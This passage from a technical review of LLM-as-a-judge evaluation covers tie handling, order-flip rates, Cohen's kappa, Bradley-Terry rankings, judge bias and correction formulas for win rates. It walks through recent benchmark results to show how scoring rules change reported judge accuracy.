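JudgeBench drew on LiveBench and LiveCodeBench partly to avoid this problem. That protected it when it came out in 2024, but its 350 pairs have not changed since, and a model trained in 2026 could have seen them all. Anyone can check for this by running the JudgeBench pipeline again on questions published after a judge's training data ends. If the judge does much worse on new pairs of similar difficulty, memorization probably raised its score on the old ones.

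## How verdicts are scored against gold labels, and how current judges do

On the same 350 JudgeBench pairs, GPT-4o scored 50.86% in one study and 66.7% in another. The studies used different prompts and scoring rules. One required the judge to pick the right answer in both orders, while the other used one order and left out ties. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the scoring rule and what score guessing would get under it.

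### Accuracy and ties

Suppose every gold label names a winner. A judge gets R pairs right and W pairs wrong, and names no winner on the remaining T, because it declares a tie or its reply is unreadable. Then

accuracy = R / (R + W + T)

accuracy without ties = R / (R + W)

The second formula measures how often the judge is right when it names a winner. It doesn't measure how often the judge names one, so a judge can score well by declaring a tie on every hard pair.

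Counting only the votes where both the judge and the voter chose a winner can hide differences between judges. In Chatbot Arena results from 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with voters in 87% of such cases, Claude-v1 in 84% and GPT-3.5 in 83%. But GPT-4's figure covers 1,944 of about 3,060 votes and Claude-v1's only 1,475, because Claude-v1 more often declared a tie or changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Across all the votes, GPT-4 picked the voter's winner about 55% of the time and Claude-v1 about 40%.

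Human labels can also be ties. When ties are included, the agreement expected from random guessing falls from one half to one third, and GPT-4's agreement with human raters on MT-Bench's first-turn questions falls from 85% to 66%.

### What guessing earns when both orders count

Under JudgeBench's both-orders rule, a judge gets credit if it picks the correct answer in both orders, or in one order with a tie in the other. Tan and colleagues count two ties, or a different winner in each order, as an error.

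Under this rule, the score from guessing depends on how the judge guesses:

| Judge that ignores correctness | Score in one order | Score in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every call | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer, when length is unrelated to correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Picks first, second or tie at random for every call | 33% | 33% |

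A judge that guesses at random is right in both orders with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A judge that always picks the first answer is never right in both orders, because swapping the answers reverses its verdict. A judge that follows an irrelevant feature of the answers picks the same answer in both orders, so it is right in both on half the pairs.

If the judge never declares a tie, it picks the correct answer in both orders on a share c of pairs, the wrong answer in both orders on a share w, and a different answer in each order on a share f (the flip rate), so c + w + f = 1. On a flipped pair, exactly one of the two calls is right, so the accuracy of a single call, averaged over both orders, is c + f/2. A judge with no information is right as often as it is wrong on the pairs that do not flip, so its both-orders score c is (1 − f)/2, which is 50% only if it never flips.

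Skywork-8B, a model trained for judging, was right in both orders on 53.43% of the pairs and flipped on 18.86%. It returned no ties or unreadable replies, so it was wrong in both orders on the remaining 27.71%. Its single calls were right 62.9% of the time. An uninformed judge with the same flip rate would be right in both orders on about 41% of the pairs, so the 53.43% should be compared with that figure rather than with 50%.

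### GPT-4o at 50.86% and Mistral-7B at 7.43%

Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.86% with the bare prompt as no better than random guessing. That is true only if GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. The table shows what the same score would mean at different flip rates:

| Flip rate | Accuracy of a single call | Accuracy on pairs that did not flip | Score of an uninformed judge |
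|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 50% |
| 10% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 60.9% | 63.6% | 40% |
| 30% | 65.9% | 72.7% | 35% |

If GPT-4o was as accurate with the bare prompt as in the later measurement (66.7% in one order), its both-orders score implies a flip rate of about 32%, near the bottom of the table. This is only a plausibility check because the prompts were different, but Norman and colleagues measured a flip rate of 38.0% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini on these pairs. GPT-4o was probably a weak and inconsistent judge that still did clearly better than guessing.

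The same correction applies to several of the trained judges that Tan and colleagues place below a "random guessing baseline of 50%". Prometheus2-7b scored 34.86%, but its verdicts were inconsistent on 52.29% of pairs. An uninformed judge with the same inconsistency rate would score at most about 24%.

Mistral-7B scored only 7.43%, or 26 of 350 pairs, because the scoring rule requires a correct verdict in both orders and the model usually chose the answer shown first. It chose the first answer in 624 of 700 calls, so it chose the second in at most 76. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders must choose the second-shown answer once, so at most 76 pairs can have had a consistent verdict. The model was right on 26 of the consistent pairs, so it was wrong on at most 50. If the other 76 replies all chose the second answer, the accuracy of a single call was between 46.6% and 53.7%, close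 to the 50% expected from guessing. A judge that chose the second answer at random in 76 of 700 calls would be right in both orders on about 9.7% of pairs.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between the verdicts and the gold labels, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the two sets of labels were unrelated but each label kept its overall frequency. p_e equals the judge's share of each label multiplied by the gold share of that label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

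If 90 of 100 gold labels are "A", a judge that always returns "A" has an accuracy of 90%. Its expected chance agreement, p_e, is also 0.9, so its kappa is 0. In the standard RewardBench order, where every gold label is "A", any judge that sometimes returns "B" has a kappa of 0, whatever its accuracy.

With two equally common gold labels and no ties, p_e is 0.5 and κ = 2p_o − 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With three labels that are equally common in both the gold labels and the judge's verdicts, p_e is 1/3 and the same accuracy gives a kappa of 0.625.

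### Results for 21 judges in spring 2026

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They turned off built-in reasoning where possible, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a small reasoning budget and two models had no setting for it. They also saved each judge's free-form reasoning, so the prompt probably left room for a written explanation. The results therefore come from short single calls, but the judges may have written more than a verdict.

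The accuracy figures leave out ties:

| Judge | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 95.6% | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 94.3% | 0.879 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 0.484 | 92.0% | 0.782 | 94.2% | 0.871 |
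| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 92.0% | 0.834 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.6% | 0.461 | 86.4% | 0.720 | 93.7% | 0.873 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 94.0% | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 75.1% | 0.487 | 90.6% | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 69.6% | 0.372 | 90.1% | 0.798 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 | 88.3% | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 89.2% | 0.769 |
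| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 | 82.9% | 0.616 |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges score between 78.8% and 85.1%, and GPT-4 had already reached 85% in 2023, under a somewhat different rule for ties. The benchmark has little room to show progress, because of the limit of about 89% calculated earlier for agreement with a single rater. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa on MT-Bench barely moves, from 0.451 to 0.451 to 0.457. On JudgeBench it rises from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606. (GPT-4o has a handicap there, since it wrote the answers.)

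The top seven judges on MT-Bench are within about 5 points of kappa of each other, so a small change in kappa can move a judge several places. Ranks also differ between benchmarks. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 is 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues sensibly recommend testing a judge on at least one preference benchmark and one correctness benchmark.

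The JudgeBench scores cannot be compared with those of Tan and colleagues until the scoring rules match. If there are no ties, subtracting half the flip rate from the single-order accuracy gives a rough both-orders score. Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 95.6% to about 94.5%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 66.4% to about 54%. GPT-4o-mini drops from 67.6% to about 48.6%, close to the 50.00% it scored in both orders with the Arena-Hard prompt. The scoring rule therefore explains most of the nearly 18-point difference between the two studies' scores for GPT-4o-mini. The best 2026 judges rarely flip, so their gain is real rather than an effect of the scoring rule.

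### Why 85% accuracy appears beside a kappa of 0.48

On MT-Bench, kappa is 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than accuracy for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They state that, with three balanced labels and p_e of about 1/3, an accuracy of 80–85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

With balanced labels, an accuracy of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 for two labels and 0.78 for three, not 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 would require the agreement expected by chance, p_e, to be about 0.71. That would happen if, for example, the raters and the judge both preferred the same position about 83% of the time.

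The missing piece is almost certainly the ties. The accuracy figure leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie, while the definition of kappa in the study uses the full set of labels, which on MT-Bench includes ties. Suppose 20% of the human labels are ties, the rest are evenly split, and the judge never declares a tie. If it is right on 85% of the decided pairs, it agrees with 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% of all the labels. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so

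κ = (0.68 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.47

In this example, accuracy and kappa are 38 points apart. Including ties accounts for 17 of those points, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 21. The 2023 data also fit this explanation. GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties included gives a kappa of about 0.49 if p_e is 1/3.

Measured by kappa, the judges match individual raters about as well as the raters match one another. The judges' kappa is 0.48, and the raters' 63% agreement, with ties included, is a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation.

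On JudgeBench, the gap between accuracy and kappa ranges from 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 38.5 for Mixtral 8x22B. This contradicts Norman and colleagues' conclusion that the size of the gap depends on the benchmark, not the judge. With two balanced labels and no ties, accuracy minus kappa equals the error rate, so weaker judges have larger gaps.

Ties can even change which judge comes first. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher accuracy (96.4% against 95.6%), but Claude Opus 4.6 has the higher kappa (0.875 against 0.841). Neither accuracy corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 350, so the calculation must have left some verdicts out. Suppose it left out a share t of the pairs and kappa counted them as disagreements. If a is the accuracy on the rest and the gold labels are balanced, then

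κ = (1 − t)(2a − 1) / (1 + t)

Solving for t gives about 5% for Gemini and 2% for Claude. If those verdicts were counted as errors, Gemini's accuracy would be about 92% and Claude's about 94%. With 350 pairs, that difference is still too small to show which judge is better. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the number of ties and calculating accuracy and kappa on the same pairs.

### Scores of newer judges

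Li and colleagues tested models released after the 21-judge study. Their judges returned a verdict and label probabilities in one call, with no written rationale, and the reasoning models ran at low effort. Each pair appeared in only one order, chosen at random, and invalid replies counted as errors.

| Judge | JudgeBench, Li and colleagues | RewardBench sample, Li and colleagues | JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues |
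|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 92.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 92.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 92.5% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 91.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| JEV | 78.6% | 92.5% | not tested |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 74.3% | 92.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 90.9% | 75.1% |

In this table, the two studies' scores for the same model on the same pairs differ by up to 10 points, and neither study's scores are consistently higher. GPT-5.4 did better when it could reason a little, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in the study that left out ties and probably allowed an explanation. A published accuracy depends on the model, prompt, settings and scoring rule, so readers should not combine scores from different studies into one ranking.

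RewardBench hardly separates these judges any more. JEV and GPT-6 Astra are level on it but 14.5 points apart on JudgeBench.

To check the gold labels, Li and colleagues asked a reviewer to recheck 163 items that JEV or GPT-6 had got wrong. The reviewer could not see the labels or the judges' verdicts. On JudgeBench, the two judges disagreed on 69 pairs. The reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and could not decide the other 11. Bad labels therefore do not explain GPT-6's lead on JudgeBench.

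The result was very different on HaluEval, where the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports a single answer. One reviewer rechecked only the items that at least one of the two judges had got wrong according to the original labels. Both judges had disagreed with the label on 26 of these items, and in 24 of those the evidence did not support the label. With the reviewer's labels, GPT-6's accuracy on a sample of 240 answers rose from 86.7% to 98.3% and JEV's from 87.5% to 95.8%, which put GPT-6 ahead. The recheck could not find wrong labels that both judges had agreed with.

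### Correctness and preference give different pictures

Kimi K3's scores on JudgeBench and Arena-Expert, mentioned at the start, are part of a wider pattern. It was the most accurate overall of the 21 judges that Cao and colleagues tested, but its lead depended heavily on where the labels came from:

| Source of the labels | Kimi K3 | Average of 21 judges |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 94.4% | 84.6% |
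| JudgeBench | 93.5% | 73.2% |
| RM-Bench, plain correct answer against elaborate wrong one | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| MT-Bench votes | 72.8% | 62.1% |
| Arena votes, general | 64.0% | 60.4% |
| Arena-Expert votes | 59.0% | 59.6% |

Kimi K3 was 20 points better than the average judge on JudgeBench but no better on Arena-Expert. The JudgeBench figure comes from 154 pairs and the Arena-Expert figure from 449, so each could be off by a few points, but sampling error cannot explain a difference of more than 30 points.

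The treatment of ties is again part of the explanation. Cao and colleagues dropped pairs with tied labels but gave judges no credit for declaring a tie on the remaining pairs. Preference pairs are often close, so this rule probably lowers judges' scores more there. It would explain why Qwen3.5-122B scored only 50.6% on the MT-Bench votes, while every judge in the other study scored at least 78.8% on votes from the same benchmark. When Cao and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with a weighted sum of its attribute judgments, which always produces a winner, the score rose to 79.9%. But they had fitted the weights to the voters' choices, so some of the gain came from learning what these voters value.

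On Arena-Expert, the same treatment raised Kimi K3's score only from 59.0% to 62.4%, so ties are evidently not the main obstacle there. Disagreement among people is a more likely one. On 21 pairs chosen because judge models had split over them, two human raters agreed only 57.6% of the time. Under the model used earlier for MT-Bench, even a judge that always picked the raters' shared preference would match a single voter on only about 69% of such pairs. These pairs are harder than average, but many Arena pairs may resemble them.

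Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's agreement with raters rose from about 70% when the two systems were equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better. Agreement will therefore be higher on a benchmark that mixes strong and weak systems than on one that compares only strong systems, even with the same judge and raters.

Getting better at solving problems helps a judge on JudgeBench, where one of the two final answers is wrong, but it cannot help much when both answers are correct and the voter chose between a brief answer and a detailed one. A developer who wants to know whether a judge will catch the answer of 90 days should therefore look at the correctness score.

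### Harder benchmarks

Some tasks remain difficult for judges even with correctness labels. IF-RewardBench tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions better. The 21 judges in the study by Cao and colleagues averaged 54.7%, just above the 50% expected from guessing. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 73.8%. Tie verdicts also lower these scores, but the judges disagreed with one another more often on IF-RewardBench than on any of the other 16 sources.

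GPT-6 picked the right answer out of four in 75.0% of 100 RewardBench 2 prompts. By the calculation given earlier for that benchmark, this corresponds to about 91% accuracy per pair, which is close to GPT-6's accuracy on ordinary pairs. Choosing among four answers is therefore easier than the 75.0% score suggests.

In the study by Li and colleagues, judges did worst at detecting hallucinations in general free-form responses without a reference text. GPT-5.4 was right on 56.0% of 200 responses, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% and JEV on 53.5%, where chance is 50%. Their average stated confidence was above 0.9. The task was pointwise, meaning the judges assessed one response at a time instead of comparing two. The researchers did not recheck these labels or test GPT-6 on them, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the judges.

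Judges also have trouble evaluating AI agents' work. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) asked six judges to score sequences of tool calls, in which a model uses outside software and later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. The judges rated four properties, such as whether the model chose the right tools, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a program that had the correct sequence. When the judges did not have that sequence, all six agreed with the program 77–82% of the time on hard tasks, whatever their size.

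These percentages are not comparable with pairwise accuracy, because the judges scored one output at a time on several scales and the agreement expected from guessing is different. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the narrow range to a structural ceiling that larger models cannot overcome. Six judges are too few to support that conclusion, and imperfect reference ratings could produce a similar ceiling. Two other results leave that possibility open. Showing the judges the correct sequence reduced agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Also, QwQ-32B agreed most with the program, while GPT-oss 120B agreed most with human raters.

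## What errors on single pairs do to rankings of systems

A judge that errs on one pair in five can still rank systems correctly if its errors cancel out between systems, while a more accurate judge can get the order wrong if its errors keep favouring the same system.

### Win rates and two kinds of error

Suppose system X gives the better answer on a share w of the questions, and the judge picks the better answer with probability a, whichever system wrote it. The measured win rate is then

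aw + (1 − a)(1 − w) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

If X's true win rate w is 60% and the judge's accuracy a is 80%, X's measured win rate is 56%. The errors shrink its lead over an even split from 10 points to 6, but X stays ahead. The smaller lead takes more data to detect. A 10-point lead exceeds the usual 95% margin of error after about 96 comparisons, and a 6-point lead after about 267. When errors are random, enough questions will put the systems in the right order, but the measured win rate will still be too close to 50%.

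One-sided errors, by contrast, can make one of two equally good systems look better. Suppose X and its opponent are evenly matched, and the judge is right on 85% of the questions where X's answer is better but on only 70% of those where it is worse. X's expected win rate is then 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 57.5%. Adding questions makes the evaluator more confident in this figure, even though the true rate is 50%. The assertive system that won 82% of its comparisons without being more accurate benefited from errors of this kind. Position bias has the same effect if the evaluator always lists one system first.

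Favouritism towards a model family is also one-sided. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated GPT-4's bias towards systems from its own provider on MT-Bench at 0.411. If that figure is in log-odds, as is usual for such estimates, the bias would raise a system's win rate against an equally good opponent from 50% to 60%.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Win rates are hard to compare when systems have faced different opponents. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each system i a strength θᵢ and setting the probability that i beats j to

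P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The difference in strength between two systems is the log-odds that the first beats the second. The fitting program finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. It does this by maximising the sum of Wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j) over all pairs, where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. Adding the same number to every strength changes no probability, so the results determine only the differences between strengths.

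If X beats Y in 73% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 73%, each gap is about 1. The gap between X and Z is then about 2, and the model predicts that X will beat Z 88% of the time, even if the two were never compared.

Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a gap of 1 in strength becomes about 174 points. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks language models on data science tasks using 2,038 human votes, rates Claude Opus 5 at 1,858 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,725. On the usual scale, that 133-point gap predicts that Opus would win 68% of direct comparisons. This figure can't be read from their raw win rates, 88.5% and 78.6%, because those include comparisons with many weaker models.

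When every system is compared with every other equally often, simple win counts do almost as well as Bradley-Terry. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that Liusie and colleagues (2024) found the two methods nearly identical when all pairs were available and Bradley-Terry slightly better when only some were.

### When verdicts form a loop

A Bradley-Terry ranking gives each system a single strength score, so it cannot represent non-transitive verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If each of these wins is by 60% to 40%, the best fit gives all three systems equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pair.

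*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's choices form a loop, where it prefers system A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. On AlpacaEval's instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed a loop 4.0% of the time when the three systems differed clearly in quality and 8.5% of the time when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices formed a loop on 21–23% of instructions in every case. Picking each winner by coin toss would produce a loop 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably close to guessing.

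These contradictions largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions and both answer orders. Among 20 systems, they found no loop in the overall win rates. But the ranking still depended on which system served as the baseline, because one system can have a higher win rate than its rival against one baseline and a lower win rate against another. Comparing every system with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model removed the dependence on a single baseline. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (Kendall's tau) from 0.821 to 0.863.

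In such a tournament, adding a system to a leaderboard of 20 takes 19 sets of comparisons instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduced this to about five by comparing the new system with those near its estimated strength.

### Close pairs and far pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual checks on judges give too much weight to pairs that hardly affect a ranking. Let Δ be the difference in strength between two items. The two possible verdicts have log-probabilities that differ by exactly |Δ|:

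| Strength gap (Δ) | Probability that the stronger item wins | Cost of a flip in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 |

Under the model, a flip on the closest of these pairs is ordinary noise, but a flip on the pair farthest apart is strong evidence of an error and is penalized 30 times as heavily.

A flipped judgment damages a ranking more when the two items are far apart in true strength, and the likelihood alone doesn't explain why. In a complete tournament, every flip moves one win from the better item to the worse one. This matters little if the items belong near each other anyway, but if they are far apart, it lowers a strong item and raises a weak one. The win totals then follow the true strengths less closely, by an amount proportional to the strength gap Δ.

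Brocai and Becker tested the argument with simulated judges that all agreed with simulated humans on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The more disagreements fell on pairs far apart in quality, the worse the resulting ranking. A judge that recognises large differences in quality but decides close pairs by length would therefore rank items much better than a judge with the same agreement score that does the reverse. The effect weakens at higher agreement rates, where all the simulated judges come close to the correct ranking.

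They then had six small judges from OpenAI, Mistral and Google compare real texts in both orders. One set contained 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other contained 200 student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. For each judge and set, the researchers measured consistency (the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders) and how well the judge's ranking matched the human one.

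Across the 12 combinations, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs (not statistically significant), and 0.25 with consistency on the closest quarter. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well (0.68 and 0.69).

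The sample has only twelve data points, which come from the same six judges used twice. A correlation of 0.56 that is not statistically significant in so small a sample may still be real. When the published figures are used to calculate each set separately, the correlation for overall consistency is about 0.37 on the passages and 0.83 on the essays, so overall consistency was a fairly good guide on the essays. The correlation for far pairs is high in both sets.

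The study also included no chatbot answers or large judges. A leaderboard of leading models may contain mostly close pairs, and its readers want to know which of two similar systems is better. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more on such a leaderboard.

### Rankings checked against accuracy

If the questions have an answer key, an evaluator can check whether ranking models by a judge's preferences gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Remeli and Hardt (2026) did this on five benchmarks in *Correct Looks Better*. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. The judge saw pairs of answers without the key and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct.

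The table gives Kendall's tau between each ranking and the accuracy ranking. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. For the last column, it marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Pairwise verdicts with Bradley-Terry | Separate marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (university-level knowledge) | 12 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
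| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 13 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

A tau of 0.85 means that 7.5% of the pairs of models are in the wrong order. Remeli and Hardt's conference slides give a tau above 0.79 for all benchmarks. That figure matches the average of the five benchmarks, but the tau for SimpleQA is well below 0.79.

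SimpleQA is also the only benchmark in the table where comparing answers beat marking them separately. The judge could answer 4.9% of its questions, so Remeli and Hardt conclude that comparison is safer when the judge may be weaker than the systems it ranks. Two other weak judges also did better by comparing answers, but one of them, phi-4, still reached a tau of only 0.16 on SimpleQA. Gemma 3 27B was an exception, with a tau of 0.24 when comparing answers and 0.67 when marking them separately.

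In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on features other than correctness. A ranking built from these verdicts alone still had an average tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs, although such verdicts should have been useless for ranking by accuracy.

One reason was that the weaker models often kept repeating text after their final answer, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. To test its effect, they took 500 BBH pairs without echo in which both answers were right or both were wrong, and added repeated text to one answer. The judge, OpenAI's o3, chose answer A 65% of the time in the original pairs, 29% when A had the echo, and 81% when B had it. The slides report this as a drop from 81% to 29%, which compares the two altered versions and leaves out the original. When exactly one answer was right, echo had no clear effect,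 though with 108 pairs per condition, a shift of up to 21 points remains possible.

A surface feature thus helped the ranking because it happened to coincide with low accuracy. Echo appeared in none of GPT-4o's BBH answers and in 98% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model. Current leading systems rarely fail in this way, so a judge comparing them would have to rely on other cues, which may be unrelated to accuracy or may favour the less accurate system. The models in the study also ranged from tiny ones to Claude Opus 4, and the researchers dropped models within one percentage point of another's accuracy. Wide gaps in accuracy make ranking easier, although restoring the dropped models on GSM8K lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

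### Rankings without an answer key

Feuer and colleagues are much more pessimistic about Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 open-ended questions. They had judges rate pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. A regression on the five ratings left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. After the benchmark's Bradley-Terry step, which combines the verdicts into a score for each system, the same kind of regression left only 0.2% unexplained. They conclude that this step hides the uncertainty and makes a noisy ranking look stable.

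Averaging would produce much of that change even if the ranking were sound, because random variation in single verdicts cancels out over hundreds of questions. A verdict that the five ratings don't explain may still be correct. Feuer and colleagues had no outside labels in this analysis, so it can't show that the final order was wrong. Their warning still holds for one-sided errors, because averaging doesn't remove them and they can't be seen in a smooth ranking.

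Human votes offer a more direct test on open-ended questions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current judges compare the pairs of answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine systems, with each pair shown in both orders. For 23 pairs of systems, the voters' win rate was at least 10 points away from 50%. The last column shows for how many of these 23 the judge favored the same system as the voters in at least 95% of repeated samples, using at most 100 verdicts per pair of systems.

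| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | System pairs decided as the voters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 23 |

The first two judges often disagreed with individual voters but produced almost the same ranking. Twenty-five verdicts were enough for each of their 22 pairs, while eight of the 23 pairs judged by humans needed 50 or more votes. Luna's errors did not average out, because it favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did, and more verdicts would not remove that preference.

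These figures measure agreement with voters' taste, so they don't show that Haiku is a better judge of correctness than Opus. With only nine systems, a few reversed pairs also change tau a lot.

Other studies also find that rankings depend on the judge, though not on every benchmark. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models came first on MT-Bench depending on which of five judges scored them, but on MindEval, four of the five judges gave the same order. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that judges' rankings typically correlated with those of human panels at 0.35 or less.

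### Correcting a win rate

If an evaluator knows how often the judge errs in each direction, simple algebra can undo a one-sided error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. Let w be system X's true win rate and p the rate measured by the judge. Let q₁ be the share of X's true wins that the judge gets right, and q₀ the share of its true losses that the judge gets right. Then

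p = q₁w + (1 − q₀)(1 − w)

and solving for w gives

w = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the earlier example, q₁ was 0.85, q₀ was 0.70 and the measured win rate was 57.5%. The corrected rate is (0.575 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.275 / 0.55 = 50%, which is the true value.

To estimate q₁ and q₀, the evaluator needs a sample of pairs that have both the judge's verdict and a trusted label, usually from people. The sample must include enough pairs that X won and enough that it lost. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 judged pairs and a separate labelled sample of 100 wins and 100 losses. The uncorrected result is 57.5%, give or take 3 points, a range that excludes the true value. The corrected result is 50%, give or take about 12 points.

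Counting X's wins in 200 randomly chosen pairs labeled by people, without using the judge, gives a margin of error of about 7 points. For a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses, the correction can give a smaller margin only if the judge's accuracy is above about 85% and the true win rate isn't too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena data met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where agreeing with people was easier. Han and Kim also cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that, when a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

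Rankings can also be wrong because error rates differ between systems. If an evaluator applies the same q₁ and q₀ to every system, the formula stretches all the win rates by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, as long as q₀ + q₁ is above 1. To correct the ranking, the evaluator needs to estimate error rates separately for each system, which requires separate labels for each.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested this correction on six systems from Chatbot Arena. They used 10% of the human-labelled pairs to estimate the judge's error rates and repeated the test with 100 random splits. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected win rates never gave the exact human ranking, while the corrected ones did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the correction lowered exact matches from 86% to 46%, because the estimated error rates added more noise than the correction removed in bias. When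 40% of the pairs were used to estimate the error rates, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising exact matches from 61% to 75%.

The formula still works if X wins more or less often in the labelled sample than in the test, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. They may differ if, for example, the labelled answers are short and the test answers are long. When q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, the judge is barely better than guessing, and the formula divides by a number near zero, which magnifies small errors in the estimates. Ties require an extended formula with more error rates to estimate. The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct, so any mistakes in them carry over to the corrected win rate.

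## What reasoning, references and repeated calls add to the single bare call

In a bare call, the model reads one prompt and writes a few tokens. An evaluator can add written reasoning, a reference answer, repeated calls, several judges, or a stronger judge for the hard cases. Some of these additions raise accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and others lower it.

### Reasoning requested in the prompt

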